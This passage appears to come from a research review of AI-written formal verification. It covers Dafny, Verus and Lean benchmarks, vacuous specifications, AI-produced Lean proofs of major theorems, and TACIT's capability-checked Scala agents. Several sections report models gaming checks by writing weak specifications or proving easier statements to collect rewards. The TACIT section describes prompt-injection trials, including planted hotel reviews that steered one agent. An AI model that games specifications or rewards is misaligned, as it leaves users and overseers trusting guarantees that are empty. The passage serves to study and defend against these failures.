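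Claude proved these properties of the compiled code, so the libraries' developers did not have to write in Dafny or any other restricted language. If this method becomes routine, a rule that requires proofs would not have to restrict the program's language, and the losses from scarce training data and strict compilers would affect only the proofs.

The limitation to RISC-V excludes most servers and personal computers, but it may not last. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026), published a week after Anthropic's announcement, describes a proof covering the whole run of a Linux program on x86, the far more complicated instruction set that most of these machines use. Two security firms, Zellic and V12, produced the proof using frontier models under expert guidance, and they believe it is the first published proof of its kind.

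Agents have also begun to move older verified software between languages. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents working in parallel ported the CompCert compiler to Lean in six weeks. The agents could follow the original proofs, so this was easier than verifying a compiler from scratch.

### Proofs across a whole repository

Most benchmark tasks require a single function, but in a larger program the proofs depend on each other. Suppose a payment system has one module that stores balances, another that moves money and a third that reports the total. The report is correct only if the balances always add up to the money paid in. Every function in the other two modules must keep this true, including functions whose specifications do not mention it. The program's author has to notice that the whole system needs this invariant, state it once in a form the proofs can use, and prove that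 every function preserves it.

The *Vero* benchmark (August 2026) tests this with 43 multi-module Lean projects adapted from real repositories in Dafny, Verus, Coq and Python. The agent must write both the code and the proofs. The strongest agent met more than 80% of the individual specifications, but it did not find the invariants that modules shared or build up the libraries of lemmas that the deeper specifications required. It also struggled to keep the whole project consistent enough to compile.

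An agent that scores 80% on single specifications would complete a project with 20 of them only about 1% of the time, if its successes were independent. The true figure should be higher, because failures in real projects tend to cluster around a few hard parts. But under a rule that accepts only fully verified software, a project with one missing proof still fails.

Agents do better when people have already divided up the work. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) tested models on functions from verified systems written in Rust, and Claude Opus 4.5 could prove most of them correct when each came with a precise specification. The paper found no evidence that the model could break a project-wide goal into suitable specifications for each function while also fixing bugs in the code.

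*KVerus* (2026) gives the agent more help with the surrounding project. It collects definitions from other modules that a function depends on, looks up lemmas the project has already proved, and adjusts to changes between versions of Verus, which can invalidate existing proofs. It succeeded on 51.0% of tasks in benchmarks drawn from whole repositories. In CortenMM, the memory manager of an operating system written in Rust, it verified 23 functions that had lacked proofs. The proofs took 1,387 lines, about a fifth of the project's proof code, and included six new lemmas. Its developers still want people to review the proofs, since maintainers will have to update them whenever the code changes.

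## When the proof succeeds but the specification is wrong

A verifier never sees the user's request, so it cannot tell whether the specification asks for the right thing. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, illustrate this with the task of finding the largest number in a list. In Dafny, a version of their example might read:

```dafny
method Largest(xs: seq<int>) returns (best: int)
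  requires |xs| > 0
  ensures best >= 0
{
  best := 0;
}
```

A Dafny method is meant to return the largest element of a list, but its postcondition requires only that the result is not negative. The method always returns 0, and Dafny accepts it, even though the correct result for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7. Dafny would reject a correct method, because the largest element of the list −4, −2 is −2, which violates the postcondition.

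The faulty method has no loop and needs no invariant, so an agent can write and prove it with very few tokens. A benchmark that counts accepted proofs would record a success with low token use, so the performance loss would look small even though the program is useless.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates four ways a specification can go wrong, using a search task. The program receives a sorted list and a number, and must return the number's first position in the list, or −1 if it is absent.

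| Error | In the search task | Effect on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition excludes valid inputs | The list may not contain repeated numbers | Easier |
| Precondition admits invalid inputs | The list need not be sorted | Harder or impossible |
| Postcondition accepts wrong answers | Any position of the number will do | Easier |
| Postcondition rejects right answers | The answer −1 is never allowed | Impossible |

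Errors in the specification that make the proof harder show up as failed tasks and inflate the measured performance loss, while errors that make the proof easier hide the loss. An agent that writes both the specification and the program can therefore improve its score by writing a weaker specification.

### Accepted programs without a postcondition

Vempaty and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the prompts from Li and colleagues' Dafny chatbot and had it attempt three sets of Python exercises, ten times each.

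| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the verifier | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Passed the tests | 92.6% | 63.4% | 55.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs with a postcondition tied to a separate specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On LiveCodeBench, the verifier accepted 92% of the attempts, but only 55% passed the tests. Without a postcondition, Dafny proves little more than that a program terminates and performs no invalid operation, such as reading past the end of a list.

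The prompt probably explains why postconditions were so rare. Its worked example contains a method with no postcondition, followed by test cases that Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. Claude reproduced this pattern. Vempaty and colleagues blame the use of the acceptance rate as a measure rather than the pipeline.

The last row comes from an automatic check for a postcondition that names a function defined in a separate specification file. A program can fail this check and still have a complete specification. The Dafny method at the beginning of the report would fail because it states its postconditions directly. A program would also pass if its postcondition named a function that always returns "true". The 1.9% is therefore not the share of programs with a meaningful specification. The 5.3% is more informative, since the other 94.7% had no postcondition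 to prove.

Programs with a postcondition also passed the tests less often. On HumanEval, 80% of them passed, compared with 94% of those without one. This difference does not show that writing a postcondition makes a program worse, because only 86 programs had one and Claude chose when to write it, perhaps more often on harder exercises.

### Fully verified Rust programs that fail tests

Vempaty and colleagues also built a pipeline in which several agents write Dafny specifications, code and proofs, and the Dafny compiler translates the result into Rust. The pipeline counts a component as verified only if a postcondition refers to the separate specification. Even when every component was verified, 124 of 1,080 programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests on a set of basic exercises, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed on LeetCode problems from the VeriContest benchmark.

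A weak specification, the translation into Rust, the test program or a time limit could each have caused these failures, and the study does not separate these causes. The verified contest programs of Breen and colleagues, for example, failed tests only because they ran out of time or memory. The share of programs that failed because of a weak specification may therefore be lower than 11.5% or 14.8%.

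The pipeline's pass rate on the Rust problems differed by 3 to 5 percentage points from the same model's pass rate when writing Rust directly. Vempaty and colleagues do not present this difference as the effect of writing specifications, because the pipeline also divides each problem into components, gives the work to seven agents and goes through Dafny, any of which could affect the pass rate. Isolating the effect of writing specifications would take an experiment that keeps the tasks, the model, the information and the limit on repairs the same.

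### From a description to a verified program

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) tests the whole path from a plain description to a verified Rust program. The benchmark's current version has 1,006 problems from the contest sites LeetCode and Codeforces. Each problem has a description, a reference specification for Verus, a Rust solution that the site's judge accepted, a proof and two sets of test cases. At least two experts reviewed each problem.

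The benchmark scores a model's specification in two parts. The precondition must be logically equivalent to the reference precondition, meaning that both allow exactly the same inputs. A model tries to prove this in Verus, and people compare the two preconditions if the proof fails. A tool called Post2Exe translates the postcondition into an ordinary Rust program and runs it on answers known to be right or wrong. The program must accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones.

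| Solved on the first attempt | Code | Specification | Proof, with code and specification given | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.5% | 57.2% | 13.8% | 6.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.4% | 27.2% | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 22.6% | 12.9% | 3.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.8% | 17.3% | 13.5% | 3.5% |

Proving was the hardest step for these models, but Serbanuta and colleagues report that by October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 had completed Lean proofs for all the problems in a slightly earlier version. Their agents were given the specifications. The researchers say it is an open question whether this success carries over to software whose specifications someone must first write.

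The specification scores count both syntax errors and syntactically valid but wrong specifications as failures. Syntax errors, which a verifier reports and an agent can repair, made up 72% of GPT-5.5's failures. Wrong specifications without syntax errors are more dangerous, because a user who sees only a successful proof gets no warning. Among the specifications without syntax errors, about 83% of GPT-5.5's were right, but only about 42% of Claude Opus 4.7's.

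Access to tools seems to help agents write specifications. Agents in the study by Agarwal and colleagues wrote only the specification, but could run Verus and revise their drafts. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of 581 Codeforces problems, and the other leading models on 51–58%. These problems differ from those in VeriContest, so tools may not account for all of Gemini's improvement.

Counting accepted proofs can rank a model with a weak specification above one with a much stronger specification, as one LeetCode problem shows. The task is to find the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a correct program, but its postcondition stated only that the result has two elements. Verus accepted the proof, and the program passed every test. GPT-5.5 wrote a much stronger specification, which related the result to the list and the number, but could not complete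 the proof. Opus's failure showed up only in the benchmark's separate check of the specification.

On the LeetCode problems, the pipeline of Vempaty and colleagues met all the benchmark's requirements in 7.8% of attempts. They compare this with published rates of 5.5% for GPT-5.5 and 1.9% for Claude Opus 4.7, the model the pipeline uses. The comparison is uneven because the pipeline could repair its work, while each model alone answered once. The published rates also come from an earlier version of the benchmark. In the current version, GPT-5.5's scores for easy, medium and hard LeetCode problems combine to about 7.0%, which removes most of the pipeline's lead over it.

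The pipeline produced 1,316 fully verified LeetCode programs that also passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of them (41%) had a specification that passed the benchmark's specification check. Some of the other 59% may still have useful guarantees, because the benchmark also rejects a precondition that allows more inputs than the reference, and a proof under such a precondition covers more cases than necessary. Still, the specification check rejected many more programs than the hidden tests did.

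### Specifications that copy a bug

When agents write specifications for existing code, the code can also mislead them. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models the description of a contest problem and a contestant's C program. Without knowing whether the program was correct, the models had to write a specification that a verifier could check it against. A good specification should make verification fail if the program is faulty.

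With GPT-5.5's specifications, the verifier accepted 126 of 500 correct programs and 33 of 903 faulty ones. About 21% of the accepted programs were faulty, though this share would be lower in a collection with proportionally fewer faulty programs. In 27 of the 33 cases, the specification matched what the program did instead of what the description required. In the other six, it was too weak to expose the bug.

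The high rejection rate for faulty programs is also less reassuring than it looks, because the verifier rejected three quarters of the correct ones. Only 26% of the faulty programs received a specification that matched the description, according to the researchers' automatic classification. That figure may be too low, since many of GPT-5.5's specifications were too complex to classify. Wang and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning, so the results may understate what the models can do.

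### Running a specification on wrong answers

Post2Exe is useful for checking specifications written by people as well as by models. In the problem about first and last positions, the benchmark's reference specification originally accepted the answer −9, −8, which makes no sense as a pair of positions. A test with a wrong answer exposed the missing condition, and the researchers added it.

Xie and colleagues produced wrong answers by introducing bugs into correct programs, for example by reversing a comparison, and by altering correct outputs directly. The median problem has 2,610 wrong answers. Post2Exe could run 854 of the 1,006 reference postconditions, and 60 of these accepted a wrong answer. It could not run the other 152, some of which made statements about infinitely many values. Human reviewers checked those 152 and found 13 more faults. On LeetCode, the tool failed to convert 5%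 of the postconditions for easy problems and 18% of those for hard ones, where a second check would be most valuable.

The wrong answers also have to be good enough to expose errors in a specification. Agarwal and colleagues took some of their test cases from Codeforces "hacks", which are inputs that contestants design to break each other's programs. These exposed specification errors that the official tests had missed. Contest problems come with such test cases, but a company that wants a new feature may have no correct program to derive answers from.

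Testing a specification by trying to prove that it accepts an answer gives less clear results than running it. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in Rocq, a proof language similar to Lean. A proof that a specification accepts a wrong answer shows that the specification is too weak, but a failure to prove that it accepts a right answer may be due to either the specification or the model's proving ability. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, produced specifications that passed all the checks for 46 of 164 exercises, or 28%. But when Yang and colleagues ran the right-answer check on specifications written by experts, the best model could confirm only 50 of 164. The 28% is therefore poor evidence that most of the models' specifications were wrong.

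### Reading the specification

Human review can cover specifications that no tool can run, but experts do not always agree. On the 152 postconditions that Post2Exe could not run, the two reviewers initially reached the same verdict in 86% of cases. Across all its checks, the VeriContest team corrected 132 reference specifications, or 13% of the benchmark. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* reports a higher rate of faults in CLEVER, the set of 161 Lean problems, with 80 faulty reference specifications. One of them accepted an empty output. In another, a requirement about length never took effect because of the order in which Lean groups logical symbols.

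The VeriContest experts took about seven minutes to review each problem, which costs about $4 at a wage of $35 an hour. Serbanuta and colleagues report a total that works out to about $1.80 per problem for Claude Opus 5.5's proofs for almost the same problems. If these figures are typical, reviewing a specification already costs more than proving that a program meets it.

A language model can do part of the reading. The obvious method is to show it the request and the specification and ask whether they match, but Agarwal and colleagues found that such a judge missed 26% of the failures their tests caught. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) suspect in *claimcheck* that seeing the request biases the judge. Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts a list, and the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy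 it. A model that has just read "sort a list" may assume that the output must contain the original elements.

Their tool therefore has one model translate the specification into English without seeing the request, and a second model compare the translation with the request. On short Dafny specifications, it accepted about 92% of the good ones and rejected 94.5% of the faulty ones, an average of 93.1%. A single model that saw the request and the specification together averaged 84.0%, or 88.9% when given guidance on which differences matter.

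At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 specifications were faulty, the tool would flag about 170 for a person to examine and miss five or six of the faulty ones. Real mistakes may be harder to spot than the ones in this test, which Amster and colleagues took from a benchmark made by deliberately introducing errors into correct textbook examples. The advantage may also disappear with better models. The strongest judge in the study, Gemini 3.7 Flash, did about as well in a single step with the extra guidance as with the translation.

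### Testing after the proof

Ordinary tests are still useful after a proof succeeds because their expected answers can come from a source other than the specification. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes agents that wrote verified security software in SPARK, a restricted version of the Ada programming language. One program implemented FrodoKEM, which is used to agree on encryption keys and comes in several sizes. A routine packed two bits of the message into each number, which is correct for the smallest size but wrong for the larger ones. The verifier accepted the routine, which also passed the tests for the smallest size. Only tests with known answers for the larger sizes exposed the error.

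Such tests check only the program. Because the program for the search problem was correct, they could not have revealed the weakness in Claude Opus 4.7's specification. The weakness would matter when someone later asked an agent to make the program faster. The verifier would accept a new version that returned any two numbers, because that version would still satisfy the specification.

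## Mathematics in Lean and in ordinary prose

Mathematics allows a closer comparison than programming, where the Python version comes with no guarantee of correctness. A prose proof and a Lean proof of the same theorem should establish the same fact, and mathematicians relied on prose alone for centuries. The performance loss from working in Lean is therefore how much less an agent can prove in it, or how much more work each proof takes.

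### What Lean adds to the work

In Lean, the author has to state the theorem exactly. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of Kevin Buzzard's project to bring mathematicians to Lean, uses the example of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. A beginner might write:

```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
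  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, 2 < n → x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n
```

Lean accepts this as a statement, but it is false because the natural numbers, ℕ, include 0 in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Requiring *x* and *y* to be positive fixes it. As with a program's specification, an error that makes the statement false is soon noticed because the proof fails, but an error that weakens the theorem may go unnoticed.

Every concept in the statement also needs a definition, and Lean's mathematics library, mathlib, lacks many that current research uses. Just stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, took more than 10,000 lines of code on top of mathlib. The company Axiom Math had its AI system formalise (translate into Lean) the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The file containing the statement imports over 250,000 lines, of which about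 5,600 contain the essential definitions.

In November, Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of those definitions carefully, and considered the existence of a proof the best evidence that the statement was right. A proof would show that no group was missing from the list, since a missing group would make the theorem false and impossible to prove. But the list could still contain an extra, wrongly defined group, because the theorem requires only that every finite simple group be on it.

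Lean also demands steps that a human reader would grant. As De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, point out, mathematicians' proofs often have gaps and rely on their readers' background knowledge. A problem from a 2002 American high-school contest shows what such gaps can hide. It concerns positive whole numbers *n* for which

1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/*n*

is a whole number. A student might argue that the first three fractions add up to 41/42 and that the last is at most 1. The total is therefore more than 41/42 and at most 83/42, so it must be 1, and *n* must be 42.

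*Hilbert* (2025), a paper about an Apple system of the same name, prints a Lean proof that divides this argument into lemmas. One lemma adds the fractions, but first has to show that *n* is still not zero when Lean treats it as a fraction instead of a whole number. Another starts from the equation 41*n* + 42 = 42*nk*, where *k* is the total, and shows that *k* = 1, which includes ruling out *k* = 0. None of these steps is difficult, but the author must write each one or find a tactic that supplies it.

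### How much longer a formal proof is

The de Bruijn factor is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the same proof in prose. It is named after the mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who designed one of the first proof-checking languages. In 2000 the computer scientist Freek Wiedijk measured it at about four for several human-written formalisations. He compared compressed files so that repetitive text would count for less.

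A very large recent example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof in November 2026 after working on it with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the Lean version has about 17 million lines and an unpublished prose draft has more than 250,000 pages. That is at most 68 lines of Lean per page. If a page holds 40 lines of text, the de Bruijn factor is at most 1.7.

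Claude's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines and covers what Buzzard describes as thousands of pages of literature. Even if the literature ran to 10,000 pages, the proof would use 1,300 lines of Lean per page, or more than 30 for each line of prose.

The difference probably comes more from the prose than from Lean. Mathematicians wrote the literature on Fermat's Last Theorem for experts and left out what experts know, whereas a 250,000-page draft must spell out a great deal. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument massively. A short paper with the same ideas would greatly raise the factor for the existing Lean proof without any change to that proof.

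### Contest results in 2024 and 2025

The loss was once severe even on school mathematics. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a specialised model with 671 billion parameters, failed to prove the fraction problem in Lean in 8,196 attempts. Hilbert solved it by having a general-purpose model reason in prose and split the problem into lemmas, which a much smaller specialised model helped to prove. This example was chosen to showcase the method, so it does not represent the average problem, but it shows that a Lean prover could fail because it lacked a plan that a model could write in English.

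Olympiad results suggest that the gap was already closing in 2025. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems, three of them in Lean, enough for a silver medal. People translated the problems for the systems beforehand, and some solutions took up to three days. In 2025 the company's Gemini model worked in prose, solved five problems within the contest's time limit and reached the gold-medal standard.

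Those two results are separated by a year of general progress, so the switch to prose explains only part of the improvement. Aristotle, Harmonic's system for producing Lean proofs, also solved five of the 2025 problems. Axiom's AxiomProver solved eight of the 12 problems in Lean during the December 2025 Putnam, a harder contest for university students. These systems had different budgets, and some reasoned in prose while working toward a Lean proof, so the scores do not isolate the effect of the language.

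### Finding a proof and translating it

An agent can search for a proof directly in Lean, or it can find one in prose and then translate it. The second approach is similar to how strong agents wrote Brainfuck by way of Python, except that the agent must also fill gaps in the prose argument when translating it into Lean. If only the finished proof has to be in Lean, the loss is the extra work of translation plus any results the agent fails to translate.

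OpenAI took the second route for ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science that it released in the summer of 2026. According to the company's description, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, an internal version of its Astra model found the solutions, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then formalised each argument. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* adds that company staff helped with the formalisation.

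OpenAI said the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000. Its wording suggests a total for all ten problems, but Willison (2026) reads it as the cost per problem. Either way, the figure excludes the translation into Lean.

The delay between a prose proof and its Lean version shrank quickly during the year. In May an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. On 26 June Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a complete Lean version, produced by steering the company's Sol model, according to a mathematician's account on skybrian-links.

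Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* dates the change in machine translation to that summer. In May a paper from Meta claimed to formalise 26 textbooks, but the result was full of errors. In early September Anthropic announced that a group of agents had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and experts accepted the result. On 9 November Anthropic's researchers said the same job now took 30 hours.

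The time taken fell almost ninefold in about two months. The cost may have fallen by much more or much less, because a company can shorten the wait by running more agents at once. The same caution applies to Thakker's (2026) claim in *Lean 4 Formal Proofs* that formal proof has become about 10,000 times cheaper. In September, OpenAI announced that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. Thakker reports that the Lean verification took 17 hours and bases the claim on a contrast with an old estimate of 40 hours of human work per textbook page. This compares a computer system's running time with a person's working time and does not count the price of the computing.

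| Theorem | Prose proof | Lean proof | Reported time or cost of the Lean version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 1990s | September 2026 | 11 days, later 30 hours |
| Erdős's distance conjecture (disproof) | May 2026 | June 2026 | Not reported |
| Navier–Stokes breakdown | September 2026 | September 2026 | 17 hours |
| Riemann hypothesis | Unpublished draft | November 2026 | Not disclosed |

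Mathematicians outside AI companies can now translate their work into Lean too. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how they can verify their own papers with a subscription to a frontier model.

The two routes may also merge. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, expect AI systems to write formal proofs while they work and to use the Lean compiler to discard wrong reasoning early. An agent that works this way writes some formal steps it never uses, but does less work on arguments built on a mistake.

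### OpenAI's manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes the release as a broad range of new results with Lean formalisations. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports that the manuscripts cover 372 groups of results, and that each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

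The share of papers with Lean proofs depends on what counts as a Lean proof. Xena's post says around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. Quanta Magazine says formal proofs accompanied about a third of the results. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026), published two days after the release, counted 162 verified manuscripts, or 22%.

Part of the disagreement comes from incomplete formalisations. According to Xena's post, 290 theorems have Lean code, but for around 38 the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, in full generality, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. Excluding those 38 leaves about 250 theorems. Assuming one theorem per manuscript, that is 35% of the release, close to Quanta Magazine's figure.

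The post's author has the impression that OpenAI published before some formalisations were finished. Early publication could also explain many of the manuscripts with no Lean code, and others may have needed definitions that mathlib lacks. Nothing suggests that Lean could not express the proofs. According to Chen, OpenAI warned readers that results without a formal proof might contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is weak statistical evidence that Lean catches such mistakes, because about 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, and a single random error would fall among them more often than not. A better argument is that if a step replaces +*a* with −*a*, the next line usually does not follow, and Lean rejects it.

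The evidence from older mathematics is stronger. While formalising the classification of finite simple groups, Axiom reported 96 errors in 47 published papers. All were minor and could be fixed, but human readers had left them uncorrected.

A Lean proof does not certify the prose that accompanies it. Avigad and colleagues found that many of OpenAI's prose and Lean versions differ, some of them significantly. A release in December 2026 had a similar mismatch. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes six OpenAI papers about shapes that match a four-dimensional sphere in one mathematical sense but not in a stricter one. The Lean proof covers one such shape, which is enough to disprove a well-known conjecture, but it does not cover the papers' claim that there are infinitely many.

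### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge released the Riemann proof only in Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) estimates that the proof's 17 million lines are more than all the Lean code people have ever written. In a letter quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says that he and Claude discovered the proof and "also formalized" it. This suggests that they translated the argument into Lean instead of searching for it there from the start, although they may have used Lean to check parts of it along the way.

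The letter's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, and the release followed on 20 November, so the search and the translation together took about six and a half weeks. Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power he used, according to Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026).

Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after four checks:

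- The statement is mathlib's own, which experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Checking took far less time than writing. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker checked the whole exported proof in under 28 minutes. Compiling very large proofs, however, takes powerful hardware. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at the Fermat proof, the author's computer ran out of memory, and the company had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

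Maier writes that nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the Riemann proof from beginning to end. The Clay Mathematics Institute is withholding its $1 million prize until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026). Lean is not the main obstacle to understanding proofs of this kind, and readable prose versions of them are now scarcer than Lean versions. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result came with a prose proof that Avigad and colleagues call mostly incomprehensible, and they credit the Lean version with removing nearly all doubt about the result.

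### Proof checking as a training signal

Formal proofs are also more useful than prose proofs in reinforcement learning, which needs a reliable way to score a model's attempts. A program can check a contest answer such as "42", but a wrong argument sometimes reaches the right number. Most research theorems have no number to compare, so a person or a program has to judge the proof itself.

Another language model usually judges prose proofs, and on hard problems even a small error rate can badly distort training. Suppose a model proves a theorem correctly in 1% of its attempts, and the judge accepts every correct proof and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, the judge accepts all 100 correct proofs and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones. About 83% of the rewards then go to wrong proofs, so training teaches the model to write wrong proofs that the judge accepts.

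Lean almost never accepts an invalid proof, so its feedback is a reliable training signal even when a model rarely succeeds. Google DeepMind's 2024 system trained on this feedback by attempting many problems translated into Lean. The feedback also helps a trained model search for a proof, because the model can drop a failed step before building on it. A developer who trains a model in Lean may therefore accept lower scores at first in exchange for a reward that the model can't easily earn with a persuasive but wrong proof.

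The reward is reliable only if the checker is sound and the Lean statement matches the intended theorem. According to Xena's post, Lean had a bug in 2026 that affected the soundness of its proofs, and AI systems exploit flaws in how people score them. Partly for this reason, the Riemann proof went through several independent checkers, two of which come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. No such checker exists for the translation of a theorem from English into Lean, so a model that may choose its own translation during training can earn the full reward by proving an easier statement.

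## Agents that act through capability-checked Scala

An agent that reads a company's contracts or changes a customer's booking can do harm at any step, unlike an agent searching for a Lean proof, where the checker only needs to judge the finished proof. TACIT therefore checks the agent's steps, which the agent submits as Scala snippets instead of tool calls. Odersky and colleagues presented the system in March 2026 and revised the paper in May.

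### How Scala tracks capabilities

TACIT's capabilities are ordinary Scala values, such as a file handle or a network connection. Older capability systems enforce permissions only while a program runs. Capture checking also records in each value's type which capabilities the value can use, called its capture set.

Suppose that `log` is the handle of a file:

```scala
val shout = (s: String) => s.toUpperCase   // String -> String
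val save  = (s: String) => log.write(s)    // String ->{log} Unit
```

The comments show the types the compiler infers. `shout` converts text to capitals and uses no capability, so its capture set is empty and it counts as pure. `save` writes the text to the file, so its capture set contains `log`. Where an operation requires a pure function, the compiler accepts `shout` but rejects `save`. It would also reject a harmless function that mentions `log` only in a branch that never runs, because the capture set lists everything a function might use.

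Capture sets also limit how long a permission lasts. An agent asks for access to one folder and receives a capability it can use only inside one block of code. If the block returned a function that reads a file later, that function's type would contain the capability. The compiler rejects any result that carries the capability out of the block.

An ordinary Scala program could get round these rules by converting a value to another type without a check, or by using reflection, which looks up parts of a program by name while it runs. TACIT compiles the agent's code in safe mode, which forbids both. Code in safe mode can use only libraries that follow the same rules or that a programmer has vouched for. Machine-checked proofs exist for the underlying type system, but Odersky and colleagues describe a proof of safe mode's guarantees as a further step.

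### One program that passes and one that fails

TACIT wraps the text of a secret file in a container with the type `Classified[String]`. The container's main operation, `map`, applies a function to the hidden text and puts the result in a new container. It accepts only pure functions. This program summarises a secret contract:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/work") {
  val contract = readClassified("/work/secret/contract.txt")
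  val request = contract.map(text => "Summarise this: " + text)
  val summary = chat(request)
  writeClassified("/work/secret/summary.txt", summary)
}
```

The function inside `map` puts an instruction in front of the contract's text. It uses no capability, so the compiler accepts it. The `chat` operation sends the result to a second language model, which runs locally, has no tools and is trusted by the user. The summary comes back in a container, and the last line saves it as another secret file. The agent writes all this code without seeing any of the contract. If it prints the summary, the user's screen shows the text, but the agent receives only `Classified(****)`.

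The next program tries to send the contract to a website, where `host` and `address` say which one:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/work") {
  requestNetwork(Set(host)) {
    val contract = readClassified("/work/secret/contract.txt")
    contract.map(text => httpPost(address, text))
  }
}
```

If the agent may both read the file and contact the website, a list of permitted operations would allow both steps. But `httpPost` needs the network capability, so the function passed to `map` has that capability in its capture set. Since `map` requires a function with an empty capture set, the compiler rejects the program before it can open the file.

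Simpler versions also fail. Passing `contract` directly to `httpPost` is a type error because `httpPost` expects plain text. Converting the container to text compiles, but the website receives only `Classified(****)`. Asking for network access inside `map` fails because the request itself needs a capability. The type rules allow a function to stop with an error message that contains the secret, so TACIT catches such errors at runtime and hides their contents.

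### Secrets under attack

Odersky and colleagues tested the protection on a small software project with a folder of secrets. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 kinds of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, for 120 trials. In another 11 trials, the user asked for the secrets openly or under a false pretext. Each model ran all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets in containers and once as plain text.

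| | Secrets in containers | Secrets as plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Trials without a leak, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.5% |
| Trials without a leak, MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 91.6% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 83.3% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, MiniMax M2.5 | 90.0% | 88.3% |

Without containers, Sonnet leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax in 11. A run of 131 trials without a leak would, on its own, be compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 2%. The compiler provides a better reason for confidence because it rejects a leaking program whichever model wrote it.

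The agents could still work with the containers, and Sonnet completed more tasks with them than without. Odersky and colleagues suspect their setup caused Sonnet's lower score without containers. Sonnet often ran out of turns or time, and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection instead of finishing the task.

The guarantee covers neither wrong answers nor leaks through timing. A function inside `map` could run longer when the secret text contains a certain word, and the agent could learn from the delay that the word is there.

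External commands are a bigger gap. Once a snippet starts another program, such as a build tool, the Scala compiler cannot control what that program does. Protection then depends on the list of permitted commands. Odersky and colleagues recommend keeping this list short and using a sandbox, which confines a program to part of the computer. The gap matters most for coding agents because they constantly run other programs.

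Injected text can still influence what an agent tells its user. In one trial on AgentDojo, a standard set of office, banking and travel tasks with injections, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted reviews in which an attacker had planted a recommendation for a different one. The benchmark counted this as a successful attack, the only one against TACIT. The type rules allowed it because hotel reviews are public and the user is allowed to read them.

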